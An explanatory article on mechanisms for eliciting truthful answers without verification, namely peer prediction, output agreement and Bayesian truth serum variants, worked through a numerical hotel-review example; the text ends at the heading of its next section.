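# Peer prediction, the Bayesian truth serum and eliciting truth without verification

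## The problem of rewarding answers that cannot be checked

Peer prediction is a family of methods for paying people to tell the truth when nobody can check their answers. Each person's reward depends on how their answer compares with other people's answers, or with forecasts of those answers. Economists and computer scientists call the underlying problem information elicitation without verification. Much of the work on it goes back to two papers. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) introduced the peer-prediction method, and *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposed rewarding answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviewed more than 25 mechanisms of this kind.

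This problem is common. Travellers read hotel reviews, but there is no official measure of a pleasant stay to check them against. When a patient takes a doctor's advice not to have an operation, nobody sees how the operation would have gone. Drug trials depend on volunteers to report their own side effects and admit whether they drank alcohol during the trial, which only they know. In other cases, the truth comes out too late to be useful. In Lehmann's example, a manager wants to know how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter. An employee who can collect her reward only if the firm survives does best to report zero risk. Newer work considers the same problem when people rank conference papers, or rank a language model's answers so that developers can train the model on their preferences.

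The simplest arrangement is to pay everyone the same fee for answering. A flat fee does not punish honesty, and people with nothing to gain from a lie often tell the truth. It does not reward honesty either. Miller and colleagues separate two troubles here. Forming an opinion takes time and the benefit goes to strangers, so too few people do the work; and those who do answer may want to be nice, or fear retaliation, or care how they look. Under a flat fee the careful reviewer and the careless one earn the same, as do the candid and the polite. Slashdot, a technology news site, gave readers points for rating comments, and its staff noticed ratings that came in faster than anyone could have read the comments. (The pessimism can go too far: in a large sample from 1999, more than half of eBay transactions drew feedback.)

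The organiser should check answers against the real outcome where possible. Lehmann argues that a reward tied to that outcome makes honesty the best policy whatever other people do, while a reward tied to other people's reports makes each respondent's best answer depend on what the others say. Even an unlikely check can be enough. Experts who judge whether ten published studies would replicate have a reason to be honest about all ten if someone might repeat one of them.

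### Signals, priors and equilibrium

In the theory, each respondent has a *signal*, which is private information such as an opinion, an observation or a belief about the answer. A *peer* is another respondent whose report the organiser uses to score hers. Comparing their reports makes sense only because their signals have a common cause. For example, if two guests stayed at the same hotel, one guest's bad night is some evidence about the other's stay.

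Most of the theory also makes the strong assumption of a *common prior*, under which all respondents start with the same probabilities for the state of the world and for everyone's signals, and differ only because of what they then see. Waggoner and Chen (2013), in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, point out that two diners who both think a restaurant deserves four stars may expect quite different ratings from other people, because one of them is picky or especially fond of Chinese food. Lehmann adds that respondents in publicly available survey data often have very different priors.

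An *equilibrium* (in full, a Bayes-Nash equilibrium) is a pattern of reporting in which no respondent can gain by changing only their own reports. It is strict if any respondent who does so loses. Under a flat fee, every pattern of reporting is an equilibrium, including honesty, but none is strict. A respondent who ticks the first box on every question is paid as much as one who reads the questions, and spends less time. Designers therefore look for payments that make honesty a strict equilibrium.

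### Paying for a forecast

The main tool for this problem comes from a setting where answers can be checked. Suppose a forecaster believes that it will rain tomorrow with probability 0.7. An obvious scheme pays her the probability she announced for whichever weather occurs. If she announces a probability q of rain, she expects to receive 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q). This rises with q, so she does best by exaggerating and announcing that rain is certain.

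A *proper scoring rule* is a payment for a probability forecast that is highest in expectation when the forecast is the forecaster's real belief. Write q(x) for the probability she announced for the outcome x that occurs. Two of the best-known rules are:

- the logarithmic rule, which pays ln q(x);
- the quadratic rule, which pays 2q(x) − Σ q(y)², with the sum running over all possible outcomes y.

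For an event with two outcomes and a real belief p, the expected logarithmic score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope in q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p, positive below that point and negative above it. Under the quadratic rule a forecaster who announces q instead of p loses exactly 2(q − p)² in expectation, so the loss vanishes only for the honest forecast. For the forecaster who believes 0.7:

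| Announced chance of rain | Expected pay, probability scheme | Expected pay, logarithmic rule | Expected pay, quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | −0.611 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | −0.765 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | −∞ | 0.40 |

Both rules stay proper if the organiser multiplies all payments by a positive number or adds a constant to them. Miller and colleagues use a larger multiplier to increase the reward for good information, which can compensate respondents for the effort of getting it, and an added constant, which can turn the logarithmic rule's penalties into positive payments. However, the logarithmic rule sets no lower limit on payments, which is a problem when some probabilities are very small and respondents cannot pay large fines. The argument also depends on the assumption that people care only about their expected payment and not about risk.

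Scoring a forecast this way requires an outcome to compare it with. A hotel review has no such outcome, so the organiser can compare it only with another guest's report.

### A running example

A small example shows how the mechanisms differ. The world is good with probability 0.8 and bad with probability 0.2, as a hotel might be well or badly run. Each person independently has a good experience, h, with probability 0.8 in the good world and 0.3 in the bad world, and otherwise has a poor one, l. Everyone knows these probabilities, so they form a common prior, but each person's own h or l is private.

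Before seeing anything, a person expects h with probability

P(h) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70.

The chance that two people both see h is 0.8 × 0.8² + 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.53. The other combinations follow in the same way:

| | Peer sees h | Peer sees l | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Own signal h** | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| **Own signal l** | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.30 |

Dividing along each row gives what a person should believe about a peer once she knows her own signal:

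P(peer h | own h) = 0.53 / 0.70 = 0.757

P(peer h | own l) = 0.17 / 0.30 = 0.567

The probability that a peer saw h drops from 0.757 to 0.567 only because a person's own signal changes her beliefs about the world. Someone who saw h puts the probability of the good world at 0.64 / 0.70, about 0.91, while someone who saw l puts it at 0.16 / 0.30, about 0.53. The person who saw l therefore expects her peer's stay to have been worse than she would have if she had seen h, but she still thinks it more likely than not that the peer saw h.

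### Paying for agreement

The most direct way to use a peer's report is to reward both people when their answers match. This is called *output agreement*. *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004) describes its best-known example, the ESP game, which was built to collect descriptions of images on the web. The game randomly pairs two strangers who cannot communicate, shows them the same image, and gives them points when both have typed the same word. The instructions tell players only that they must "think like each other" and do not ask them to describe the image. Since the image is all they share, the easiest way to match is to type something about it. In four months, 13,630 people produced 1,271,451 labels.

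The first word that a pair of players agreed on in the ESP Game was often a very general one, such as "man" or "picture", so von Ahn and Dabbish barred players from reusing words that earlier pairs had matched on. This forced some variety, but players could still match without seeing the image. *Rethinking the ESP Game* (Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic, 2007) describes a program that ignored the image and predicted the next label from the labels already attached. It agreed with its human partner on 69% of all images, and on 81% of those that had at least one barred word. The labels could still be correct and useful for image search, but many of them added little to the existing ones.

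People in the running example also have an incentive to give the expected answer. If the organiser pays 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and the peer is honest, a person who saw h should say h, which matches with probability 0.757. A person who saw l should also say h, because that matches with probability 0.567, while the truth matches with probability only 0.433. Honesty is therefore not an equilibrium. If everybody says h whatever they saw, they all match and earn 1, whereas two honest people would match with probability 0.53 + 0.13 = 0.66, so the organiser pays out more and learns nothing about the hotel.

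This does not happen under every prior. With the same signal probabilities but a good world of probability 0.5, a person who saw l would give her peer a chance of only 0.41 of having seen h, and honesty would be an equilibrium. If people give the good world a prior probability above 0.7, someone who had a poor experience expects to earn more by reporting a good one, and the reverse holds below 0.2. Payments for agreement therefore fail when someone has seen something the prior made unlikely, which is when an honest report would be most useful. Miller and colleagues give the example of a buyer who has a bad experience with an eBay seller of excellent reputation. She still expects the next buyer to be satisfied, so if she is rewarded for agreeing with him, she will not report her bad experience.

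### What agreement does elicit

In *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, Waggoner and Chen (2014) prove that any output agreement game whose reward falls strictly with the distance between the two answers has a strict equilibrium in which both players give the answer that their common knowledge supports. Something is common knowledge between two players if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. If both can tell dogs from other animals, and each is sure that the other can, then it is common knowledge that a picture shows a dog. If only one of them can recognise a dachshund, "dachshund" is her private knowledge. The equilibrium holds because common knowledge is by definition the same for both players, so their answers match, and a player who alone changes her answer lowers her reward.

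In the hotel example, each guest could have seen either signal regardless of what the other saw, so only the prior is common knowledge. The prior favours h, so both guests say h. The result is much more encouraging for a question such as "what animal is this?", where specialists who share a vocabulary may agree on fairly specific answers.

Players may also fail to find this equilibrium. Waggoner and Chen construct a case with three states of the world, of probability 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, in which the right answer is A in the first state and B in the other two. Amanda can tell only whether the state is the first, and Ben can tell only whether it is the third. If Ben starts by answering honestly, he says A unless he sees the third state, because he otherwise gives A a probability of 0.53. When Amanda learns that the state is not the first, she knows that the answer is B. But she gives a probability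 of 0.58 to the second state, in which Ben says A, so she says A to match him. She now says A in every state, so Ben does best by always saying A too. In the third state, both report A even though both know that the answer is B, which is also the more likely answer given their common knowledge. The same kind of reasoning does lead players to the common-knowledge answer if they estimate the mean of some quantity and their pay falls with the square of the distance between their reports.

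Waggoner and Chen show that, without assumptions about what people know, no mechanism can guarantee a strict equilibrium in which answers are more specific than common knowledge. Suppose one respondent can tell a woodcock from a snipe, while the others see only a bird. The others behave the same way in either case, so any given report earns the expert the same whichever bird she sees. If "woodcock" is a best reply when she sees a woodcock, it is also a best reply when she sees a snipe. No payment that depends only on the reports can therefore make the truth strictly better for her in both cases.

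The theorem does not rule out mechanisms that make some assumption, and most of the field studies these. Their payments can still be simple. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) return to plain agreement, paying two people who rank the same items according to how many pairs they put in the same order. They prove that truthful ranking is the best policy under a broad class of models of how people's rankings vary, including the classical Mallows and Thurstone models. But for a single yes-or-no answer like the hotel guest's, paying for agreement fails as soon as the prior is lopsided.

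Zhang and Chen (2014), in *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction*, prove that if two different signals leave a respondent with the same beliefs about everyone else's signals, no payment can make her strictly prefer to distinguish between them in her reports, even if the designer knows the whole prior. Because her beliefs about the others are the same, each possible report has the same expected payment after either signal, so a report that is best after one is also best after the other.

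The hotel guests meet this condition. A guest who saw l believes a peer will say h with probability 0.567, and a guest who saw h believes it with probability 0.757. Payment for matching cannot separate them because both think h is the more likely report, but a proper scoring rule can. If the organiser uses one to score a forecast of an honest peer's report, the guest who saw l maximises her expected score by forecasting 0.567, which reveals her signal. Peer prediction computes such a forecast from the guest's answer, while the Bayesian truth serum asks her to state one.

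## Peer prediction: scoring an answer by the forecast it implies

The method of Miller and colleagues requires the organiser to know the whole prior. When a guest says h or l, the organiser:

1. picks another guest as her peer;
2. uses Bayes' rule to turn her report into a forecast of the peer's report, so that in the running example h becomes a forecast of 0.757 that the peer will say h, and l becomes a forecast of 0.567;
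3. scores that forecast against the peer's actual report with a proper scoring rule, and pays her the score.

Under the logarithmic rule, the possible scores are:

| | Peer says h | Peer says l |
|---|---|---|
| **She says h** | −0.278 | −1.415 |
| **She says l** | −0.568 | −0.836 |

Suppose she saw l and her peer is honest. She gives the peer a chance of 17/30 (0.567) of saying h, so she expects

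from saying l: 17/30 × (−0.568) + 13/30 × (−0.836) = −0.684

from saying h: 17/30 × (−0.278) + 13/30 × (−1.415) = −0.771

She still thinks her peer will probably say h, and if he does, she would have earned more by saying h herself. But if he says l, a false h lowers her score so much that telling the truth earns her 0.087 more on average. A guest who saw h also does better by telling the truth, with an expected score of −0.554 compared with −0.633 for lying. Neither guest has to do this arithmetic, as long as she trusts the organiser to do it correctly and expects her peer to be honest.

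### Why honesty is an equilibrium

The proof requires that different signals lead to different beliefs about the peer, as they do for the hotel guests. Miller and colleagues call this condition *stochastic relevance*. Write g(y|x) for the probability that a person with signal x gives to her peer having signal y. If the peer is honest, g(y|x) is also her probability that he will report y. When she reports x′, the organiser scores the forecast g(·|x′). Under the usual proper scoring rules, her expected score is highest only when the forecast is her real belief, g(·|x). By stochastic relevance, only the report x produces that forecast. Honesty is therefore her only best reply to an honest peer, so honest reporting is a strict equilibrium.

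Under the logarithmic rule, reporting x′ instead of x costs her

Σ g(y|x) ln [ g(y|x) / g(y|x′) ]

in expectation, with the sum running over the peer's possible signals y. This quantity is zero only if the two forecasts are the same. Miller and colleagues show that two signals lead to exactly the same forecast only by coincidence, and that a small change in the prior would separate them. A near-coincidence is still a practical problem, because when two forecasts are very close, the reward for telling the two signals apart is very small. The proof also takes the peer's honesty as given, so it does not exclude other equilibria in which nobody is honest.

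Hotel reviews usually appear one at a time, and each guest can read the earlier ones. The organiser can allow for this by updating the prior after every review and scoring each guest against the next one. But the last guest has no successor to be scored against, so she has no reason to be honest. The guest before her would be scored against that unreliable review, so she has no reason to be honest either, and so on back to the first guest. Miller and colleagues solve this by keeping the last few reviews secret until all of them are in and scoring those guests in a ring: the eighth of ten against the ninth, the ninth against the tenth, and the tenth against the eighth.

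### Covering effort and outweighing bribes

To make honesty worth more, the organiser can multiply all the scores by a constant α. If forming an opinion costs a guest c, Miller and colleagues show that she will do the work and report honestly when

α > c / (Z(1) − Z(0)),

where Z(1) is her expected score with a signal and Z(0) is the best she can expect without one.

In the running example, a guest who skips the work does best by saying h, which scores −0.619 on average. One who forms an opinion and reports it averages −0.593. The difference is only 0.026 because her opinion changes her report only in the 30% of cases where she sees l, when it raises her average score by 0.087. If the effort costs her $1, α must be more than 38 to make the work worthwhile. Her payment then varies by about $44 depending on what she and her peer say. If the organiser adds a constant so that nobody has to pay,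 an honest guest receives about $32 on average for $1 of work.

The organiser can avoid this expense by charging each guest an amount equal to another guest's score, chosen so that the guest being charged cannot influence it. With at least three guests, the payments then sum to zero, so the average guest gains nothing and some lose money. The organiser may therefore need to collect deposits in advance.

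A larger α can also outweigh an outside motive to lie. Suppose the hotel's owner offers guests $5 for a good review. A guest who saw l loses 0.087α by saying h, so she refuses the bribe if α is above about 58. The organiser therefore has to guess how large the bribes might be. Miller and colleagues add that if guests can choose how hard to work, an α large enough to defeat bribes may lead them to put in more effort than their reviews are worth.

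Because payments vary this much, a guest's attitude to risk matters. Miller and colleagues suggest paying in lottery tickets, so that the score sets her chance of winning a fixed prize. Someone who maximises expected utility then wants the highest expected score, however cautious she is about money. Scoring her against many peers and paying the average also reduces the variation, but some remains because she does not know whether the hotel is good.

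### When the organiser has the wrong prior

The main weakness of the method is that the organiser must know what each signal leads a person to believe about her peer. Suppose the guests still give the good world a probability of 0.8, but the organiser thinks it is 0.5. All the other numbers stay the same. The organiser now turns h into a forecast of 0.664 and l into a forecast of 0.411. A guest who saw l still believes 0.567, and expects

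from saying l: 17/30 × ln 0.411 + 13/30 × ln 0.589 = −0.733

from saying h: 17/30 × ln 0.664 + 13/30 × ln 0.336 = −0.704

A guest who did not see h now expects a higher score from saying h, because that answer leads the organiser to score a forecast closer to what she believes. A guest who saw h still says h, so the organiser hears h from everyone.

With the correct prior, both answers pay a guest the same if she gives her peer a 0.666 chance of saying h. Above that threshold she says h, and below it she says l. The real beliefs of 0.757 and 0.567 lie on opposite sides. The organiser's mistake lowers the threshold to 0.539, so both beliefs are above it. Frongillo and Witkowski, in *A Geometric Method to Construct Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms*, prove that every truthful *minimal mechanism*, meaning one that asks only for the answer, divides the possible beliefs in a similar way. With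 more than two answers, the dividing lines form a power diagram, which assigns each point to one of several centres.

The payments in the hotel example still reward honesty if the organiser's probability for the good world is anywhere between about 0.57 and 0.95. Much less error is tolerable when signals are weak. If guests had good experiences with probability 0.6 in the good world and 0.5 in the bad one, an organiser who used 0.75 instead of 0.8 would already be rewarding lies. Jurca and Faltings (2011), in *Incentives for Answering Hypothetical Questions*, describe earlier work on payments designed to withstand such errors, and conclude that only small errors are tolerable and that even these can require vastly higher rewards. The 2024 paper *It Takes Two* proves a guarantee of this kind for people who check computations on a blockchain. A mechanism built with a margin in favour of honesty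 stays truthful if the error in the prior is small compared with the margin.

The organiser might get the prior from past ratings. Miller and colleagues suggest sorting old products into nine types by their share of good ratings (about 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%) and counting the products in each type. This seems reasonable for a large review site, but it depends on the old ratings being honest.

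Even a good estimate fails if a respondent knows something relevant that the organiser does not ask about. Miller and colleagues give the example of an economist on a grant panel who has some idea how much the computer scientists will like a proposal. If the organiser asks only for her own opinion, she may shade it to bring the implied forecast closer to what she expects them to say. The panel can reduce this problem by asking her for a separate rating from each discipline's point of view. Respondents whose priors differ from the organiser's could also report those priors, preferably before they see the product, but the mechanism would then no longer be minimal.

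### The peer truth serum

*Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) describes a minimal mechanism that needs less knowledge. The organiser publishes a distribution R over the possible answers, such as the shares of earlier reports. A respondent who answers x receives C/R(x), where C is a positive constant, if her peer also answers x, and nothing otherwise. Agreeing on a rarer answer therefore pays more.

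If R matches the prior in the running example, R(h) = 0.7 and R(l) = 0.3. With an honest peer, the expected payments are:

| | Says h | Says l |
|---|---|---|
| **Saw h** | 0.757C / 0.7 = 1.08C | 0.243C / 0.3 = 0.81C |
| **Saw l** | 0.567C / 0.7 = 0.81C | 0.433C / 0.3 = 1.44C |

Each guest does best by answering truthfully. Someone who has seen nothing expects C from either answer, since 0.7/0.7 = 0.3/0.3 = 1, so the organiser can subtract C from every payment and leave uninformed people with nothing on average. A guest who forms an opinion averages 1.19C before that subtraction and 0.19C after it, so a C of just over $5.25 is enough to cover $1 of effort. The largest payment is then about $17.50, compared with the $44 spread under the logarithmic rule.

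To interpret the 1/R(x) payment, suppose the organiser uses R to forecast the peer's answer and scores the forecast by the logarithmic rule. One more report of x raises R(x) slightly, and the slope of ln R(x) is 1/R(x), so the payment is proportional to how much the report improves the forecast's score when the peer says x. Faltings and colleagues also show that, up to scaling, this is the only mechanism that pays uninformed people equally for every answer, is truthful when R is close to everyone's prior, and makes R accurate over time under their assumptions.

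The organiser no longer needs to know how strongly a good or bad stay changes a guest's beliefs, and guests may differ in this. Their beliefs must only be *self-predicting*: what a person observes must raise the probability of that same answer by a larger factor than it raises any other. Writing o for her observation and x for any other answer, the condition is

P(peer o | own o) / P(o) > P(peer x | own o) / P(x).

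When R equals the prior, this condition is equivalent to honesty having the highest expected payment. With only two possible answers, it holds whenever seeing an answer makes it more likely that a peer saw it too. Paying for plain agreement favors honesty only when the observed answer is the one a peer is most likely to have seen.

With more possible answers, the condition can fail in ordinary cases. Suppose 10% of hotels are excellent, and guests there have a four-star stay with probability 0.5 and a five-star stay with probability 0.4. At other hotels, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.02. A guest who has a four-star stay will think it more likely that the hotel is excellent. This multiplies her probability that a peer had a four-star stay by 1.04 and a five-star stay by 1.37, so she expects a higher score from claiming five stars than from reporting four.

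The serum also rewards honesty only on average. In the hotel example, two guests get the top payment, C/0.3, when both say l. An honest guest gets it with probability 0.13, while a guest who always says l gets it with probability 0.30. Someone who cares only about the top payment therefore does best by always saying l. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) points out more generally that some people who prefer more money to less will still prefer such a lie. Lottery tickets would help here for the same reason as before.

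### What no minimal mechanism can do

The peer truth serum still requires R to be close to the respondents' prior. With two possible answers, a person says h when she thinks the probability that her peer will say h is greater than R(h), so the hotel guests are honest only if R(h) is between 0.567 and 0.757. Jurca and Faltings prove that if the organiser does not know the prior, no minimal mechanism makes honesty a strict equilibrium for every prior the respondents might have.

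A second hotel, where everyone's prior probability of the good world is 0.3 instead of 0.8, shows why. After a good stay there, a guest assigns probability 0.24/0.45 = 0.53 to the good world and 0.255/0.45 = 0.567 to her peer having seen h. A guest who has a poor stay at the original hotel has exactly the same beliefs. If the organiser cannot tell which prior applies, each answer has the same expected payment for both guests, so a payment that makes l strictly better for the guest who saw l also makes it strictly better for the guest who saw h. Jurca and Faltings construct such pairs for any number of answers, and Faltings and colleagues show that the result still holds if all beliefs are self-predicting.

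Jurca and Faltings therefore settle for what they call *helpful reporting*, in which people are honest when R is near their prior and otherwise never report an answer that R already overstates. Suppose the original hotel's page starts with ten good and ten poor reviews. Since R(h) is 0.5, guests who saw l gain by saying h, so everyone says h. After four such reports, R(h) rises to 14/24 (0.583), and honesty becomes an equilibrium. The four reports carried no information about anyone's stay, but they brought the public figures closer to what guests believed, and a long run of honest reports would outweigh them.

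This is an improvement only if the guests' beliefs are more accurate than the public figures. Faltings and colleagues prove that R converges to the true distribution if, wherever the prior differs from R, it lies on the same side of R as the truth. They also prove that no minimal mechanism can guarantee convergence without a restriction of this kind. If only 30% of stays at the hotel are good, the false reports move R away from the truth.

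In *Partial Truthfulness in Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms with Limited Knowledge* (2017), Radanovic and Faltings let the organiser search for a suitable R. If R(h) is too low everyone says h, and if it is too high everyone says l, so, apart from random noise, people disagree most when they are honest. The organiser tries different values of R on successive groups and increasingly uses those that produce the most disagreement. The expected number of dishonest reports then grows only logarithmically with the number of respondents, and they prove that no minimal mechanism can make it grow more slowly when the organiser knows so little.

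The impossibility result applies only to mechanisms that ask for nothing except the answer. Witkowski and Parkes point out in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* that it does not cover mechanisms that also ask people to forecast others' answers. In the example, the two women would give the same forecast, 0.567, but guests with the opposite experience would forecast 0.757 at the first hotel and 0.355 at the second. The organiser could therefore learn from those guests' forecasts which prior applies.

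## The Bayesian truth serum: asking for an answer and a forecast

In Prelec's mechanism, the respondents supply the information that the organiser has to know in advance in Miller and colleagues' mechanism, so the organiser needs only the list of possible answers. Each person answers the question and also forecasts how everyone's answers will divide. For example, a hotel guest might say l and forecast that 57% of guests will say h and 43% will say l.

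Write x̄(k) for the share of respondents who give answer k, ȳ(k) for the geometric mean of the shares they forecast for k, and y(k) for one respondent's own forecast. A respondent who answers k receives

ln [ x̄(k) / ȳ(k) ] + β Σ x̄(j) ln [ y(j) / x̄(j) ],

where the sum runs over all possible answers j and β is a positive weight that the organiser chooses. The logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms, which matters for the proof below.

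The first term is the *information score*. It is positive if the answer is more common than respondents predicted and negative if it is less common. For example, an answer given by 20% of respondents has a positive score if they predicted 10%, while an answer given by 80% has a negative score if they predicted 90%.

The second term, without its weight, is the *prediction score*. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other. The respondent can influence only the part Σ x̄(j) ln y(j), which is the logarithmic scoring rule averaged over everyone's answers, so she does best by forecasting what she expects.

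### The hotel guests' scores

Suppose the hotel has so many guests that the share with a good stay is almost exactly 0.8 in the good world and 0.3 in the bad one. If everyone is honest, guests who saw h forecast that 0.757 of the others will say h, and guests who saw l forecast 0.567. The information scores are then:

| World | Answer | Actual share | Geometric mean of forecasts | Information score |
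|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | h | 0.80 | 0.715 | +0.11 |
| Good | l | 0.20 | 0.273 | −0.31 |
| Bad | h | 0.30 | 0.618 | −0.72 |
| Bad | l | 0.70 | 0.364 | +0.65 |

A guest does not know which world she is in. If she saw l, she gives the good world a probability of 0.533, so by saying l she expects 0.533 × (−0.31) + 0.467 × 0.65 = +0.14. The other expected scores follow in the same way:

| | Says h | Says l |
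|---|---|---|
| **Saw h** | +0.04 | −0.23 |
| **Saw l** | −0.28 | +0.14 |

Both guests do best by telling the truth. The guest who saw l expects only 43% of guests to say l, and under output agreement this belief made her lie. Here it does her no harm, because she expects the average forecast for l to be even lower than 43%. Other guests who saw l also forecast 43%, but guests who saw h forecast only 24%. Likewise, a guest who saw h expects 76% of guests to say h, and she expects the average forecast for h to be lower because guests who saw l forecast only 57%.

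This works because a Bayesian treats her own experience as a sample of one from the population. If she thought her stay was no evidence about anyone else's, she would have no reason to expect others to underestimate how common her answer is, and her expected score for each answer would not depend on her experience.

The mechanism also rewards effort. A guest who skips the work of forming an opinion does best by saying h, which gives an expected information score of −0.05, while an honest guest averages +0.07. The difference of about 0.125 is nearly five times the 0.026 gain under the logarithmic version of peer prediction, so the scores must be multiplied by about 8, instead of 38, to cover $1 of effort.

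### Why honesty pays in general

When there are more than two possible answers, the people who hold an answer do not always forecast the highest share for it. In the earlier example of excellent and ordinary hotels, a guest with a four-star stay expects 33% of guests to give four stars, while a guest with a five-star stay expects 44% to do so because she is more confident that the hotel is excellent. The four-star guest did better by claiming five stars under the peer truth serum, but she does best by being honest under the Bayesian truth serum. If all ratings below four stars count as one answer, she expects an information score of +0.01 from reporting four stars, −0.17 from a lower rating and −0.36 from five stars.

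The reason is that the information score is a proper scoring rule in disguise. Let W be the true state of the world, which fixes the share of people with each signal, and take any other respondent, with signal s. If he is honest, his forecast for answer k is P(k | s). Since signals are independent once the state is fixed, Bayes' rule gives

P(W | k, s) = P(W | s) × x̄(k) / P(k | s),

and therefore

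ln [ x̄(k) / P(k | s) ] = ln P(W | k, s) − ln P(W | s).

Averaging the left-hand side over all the other respondents gives the information score for answer k, because the logarithm of the geometric mean is the average of the logarithms. The respondent can change only the first term on the right-hand side, which is the logarithmic score of a forecast about the state by someone with both signal k and signal s. Reporting k amounts to submitting that forecast. If she learned s, her real belief would be the forecast that goes with her true signal, so reporting that signal truthfully gives her the highest expected score.

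Peer prediction works on the same principle, but here the other respondents' forecasts take the place of a known prior.

Prelec's theorem is that honest answers and honest forecasts together form a strict equilibrium. It rests on several assumptions:

- all respondents share a common prior, although the organiser need not know it;
- their signals are independent draws once the state is fixed;
- people with different signals make different forecasts;
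- the population is so large that no single report changes the averages (in the exact theorem it is infinite).

As in the earlier mechanisms, respondents must also care only about their expected score.

### What the score measures

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, express the average information score in terms of *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another and is zero when the two are independent. If everyone is honest, the average information score is

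I(W; own signal | peer's signal),

the mutual information between a person's signal and the state, given that one already knows a peer's signal.

In the hotel example, someone who forecasts a guest's answer from one peer's signal has an average logarithmic score of −0.593, while someone who knows the actual shares has −0.522. The difference, 0.071, is the average of the honest guests' information scores (0.7 × 0.041 + 0.3 × 0.140). On average, a person's answer scores higher the more it reveals about the state beyond what one other person's experience reveals. If all guests had the same stay in each world, one peer's signal would reveal the state and the average information score would be zero. It is also zero for a unanimous group that predicts its own unanimity.

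The average prediction score is −0.071, exactly the opposite. This holds for any set of reports, honest or not, because

average information score = Σ x̄(k) ln [ x̄(k) / ȳ(k) ]

average prediction score = Σ x̄(k) ln [ ȳ(k) / x̄(k) ].

At β = 1 the payments therefore sum to zero, so one respondent's gain is another's loss. At a smaller β the organiser pays 0.071(1 − β) per honest guest, before scaling the scores to convert them into money.

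Cvitanic, Prelec and colleagues, in *Bayesian Truth Serum and Information Theory*, break this contest down into duels. Respondent r pays every respondent s an amount proportional to

ln [ actual share of s's answer / share that r forecast for it ].

If r forecast too small a share for that answer, r pays s; if r forecast too large a share, s pays r. The amounts a person receives in all her duels add up to her information score, and the amounts she pays add up to her prediction score with the sign reversed. The total across respondents is zero because every payment goes from one respondent to another. Cvitanic and colleagues prove that seven axioms about such duels, together with a choice of scale, lead to the truth serum's formula at β = 1.

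At that weight, Prelec also proves that an honest respondent's total score equals the logarithm of the probability she gave to the true state, plus a constant that is the same for everyone. In the good world, a guest who saw h scores 0.108 in total and a guest who saw l scores −0.431. The gap of 0.539 equals ln(0.914 / 0.533), where 0.914 and 0.533 are the probabilities they gave to the good world. If the assumptions hold and everyone is honest, the organiser can therefore rank respondents by the probability they gave to the true state without knowing which state is true.

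### Three respondents instead of thousands

In a small group, one or two answers can heavily affect the actual share, and the logarithm is undefined when nobody chooses a particular answer. Prelec's version for finite groups adds one imaginary vote to each answer so that no share is zero. When it compares a respondent with a peer, it also leaves both of their reports out of the averages.

Witkowski and Parkes prove that this version can fail with three people. In the hotel example, each comparison then depends on one remaining guest. If he says h, the imaginary votes make the calculated share 2/3, while his forecast was 0.757, so h seems less popular than predicted even though the only guest counted gave that answer. A guest who saw h therefore expects an information score of −0.23 from saying h and +0.34 from saying l, and everyone does better by saying l. With these probabilities, honesty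 becomes an equilibrium only when there are nine guests. The necessary number depends on the prior, so an organiser who does not know the prior cannot tell whether the group is large enough.

A forecast of 0 or 1 can also lead to an infinite penalty. Witkowski and Parkes's *robust Bayesian truth serum* solves both problems for questions with two possible answers, and works for any group of at least three. It still asks each guest for an answer and a forecast y of the share who will say h, but it uses two other guests to score her. One is the reference, whose forecast helps to interpret her answer, and the other is the peer, whose answer she is in effect predicting.

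The organiser does not know what the guest's answer implies about her belief, so he constructs a substitute, called a *shadow* forecast. He starts from the reference's forecast, r, and moves it up if she says h and down if she says l:

y′ = r + δ if she says h,

y′ = r − δ if she says l,

where δ is the smaller of r and 1 − r, so that y′ stays between 0 and 1. Her payment is

R(y′, peer's answer) + R(y, peer's answer),

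where R is a version of the quadratic scoring rule that pays 2q − q² if the peer says h and 1 − q² if he says l. The second part rewards her own forecast in the usual way. The first part rewards her answer, because under this rule a forecast at distance d from a person's real belief costs her exactly d² in expectation. She therefore wants whichever shadow forecast is closer to what she would believe if she knew the reference's signal as well as her own.

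| Her signal | Reference's forecast | Her belief, given both signals | Shadow if she says h | Shadow if she says l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l | 0.567 | 0.423 | 1.000 | 0.133 |
| l | 0.757 | 0.676 | 1.000 | 0.514 |
| h | 0.567 | 0.676 | 1.000 | 0.133 |
| h | 0.757 | 0.783 | 1.000 | 0.514 |

In every row, the honest answer gives the closer shadow. The guest does not see the reference's forecast, but honesty is best whatever it is. On average, a guest who saw l expects 0.719 from the first part if she says l and 0.567 if she says h. A guest who saw h expects 0.757 if she says h and 0.692 if she says l.

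Witkowski and Parkes's proof depends on where the reference's forecast lies. If the reference saw h, he forecasts 0.757. Knowing both his signal and her own, the guest would believe 0.783 after a good stay and 0.676 after a poor one. His forecast lies between these two beliefs, so a step up puts the shadow closer to the first than a step down would, and the reverse is true for the second. The same holds if the reference saw l. The proof needs the quadratic rule because under the logarithmic rule the closer of two forecasts does not always have the higher expected score.

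Each payment is between 0 and 2, so nobody can lose money. The organiser can also score guests in groups of three as they arrive and publish each group's answers straight away, whereas with the original truth serum the organiser has to keep all answers secret until the survey ends.

### More than two answers

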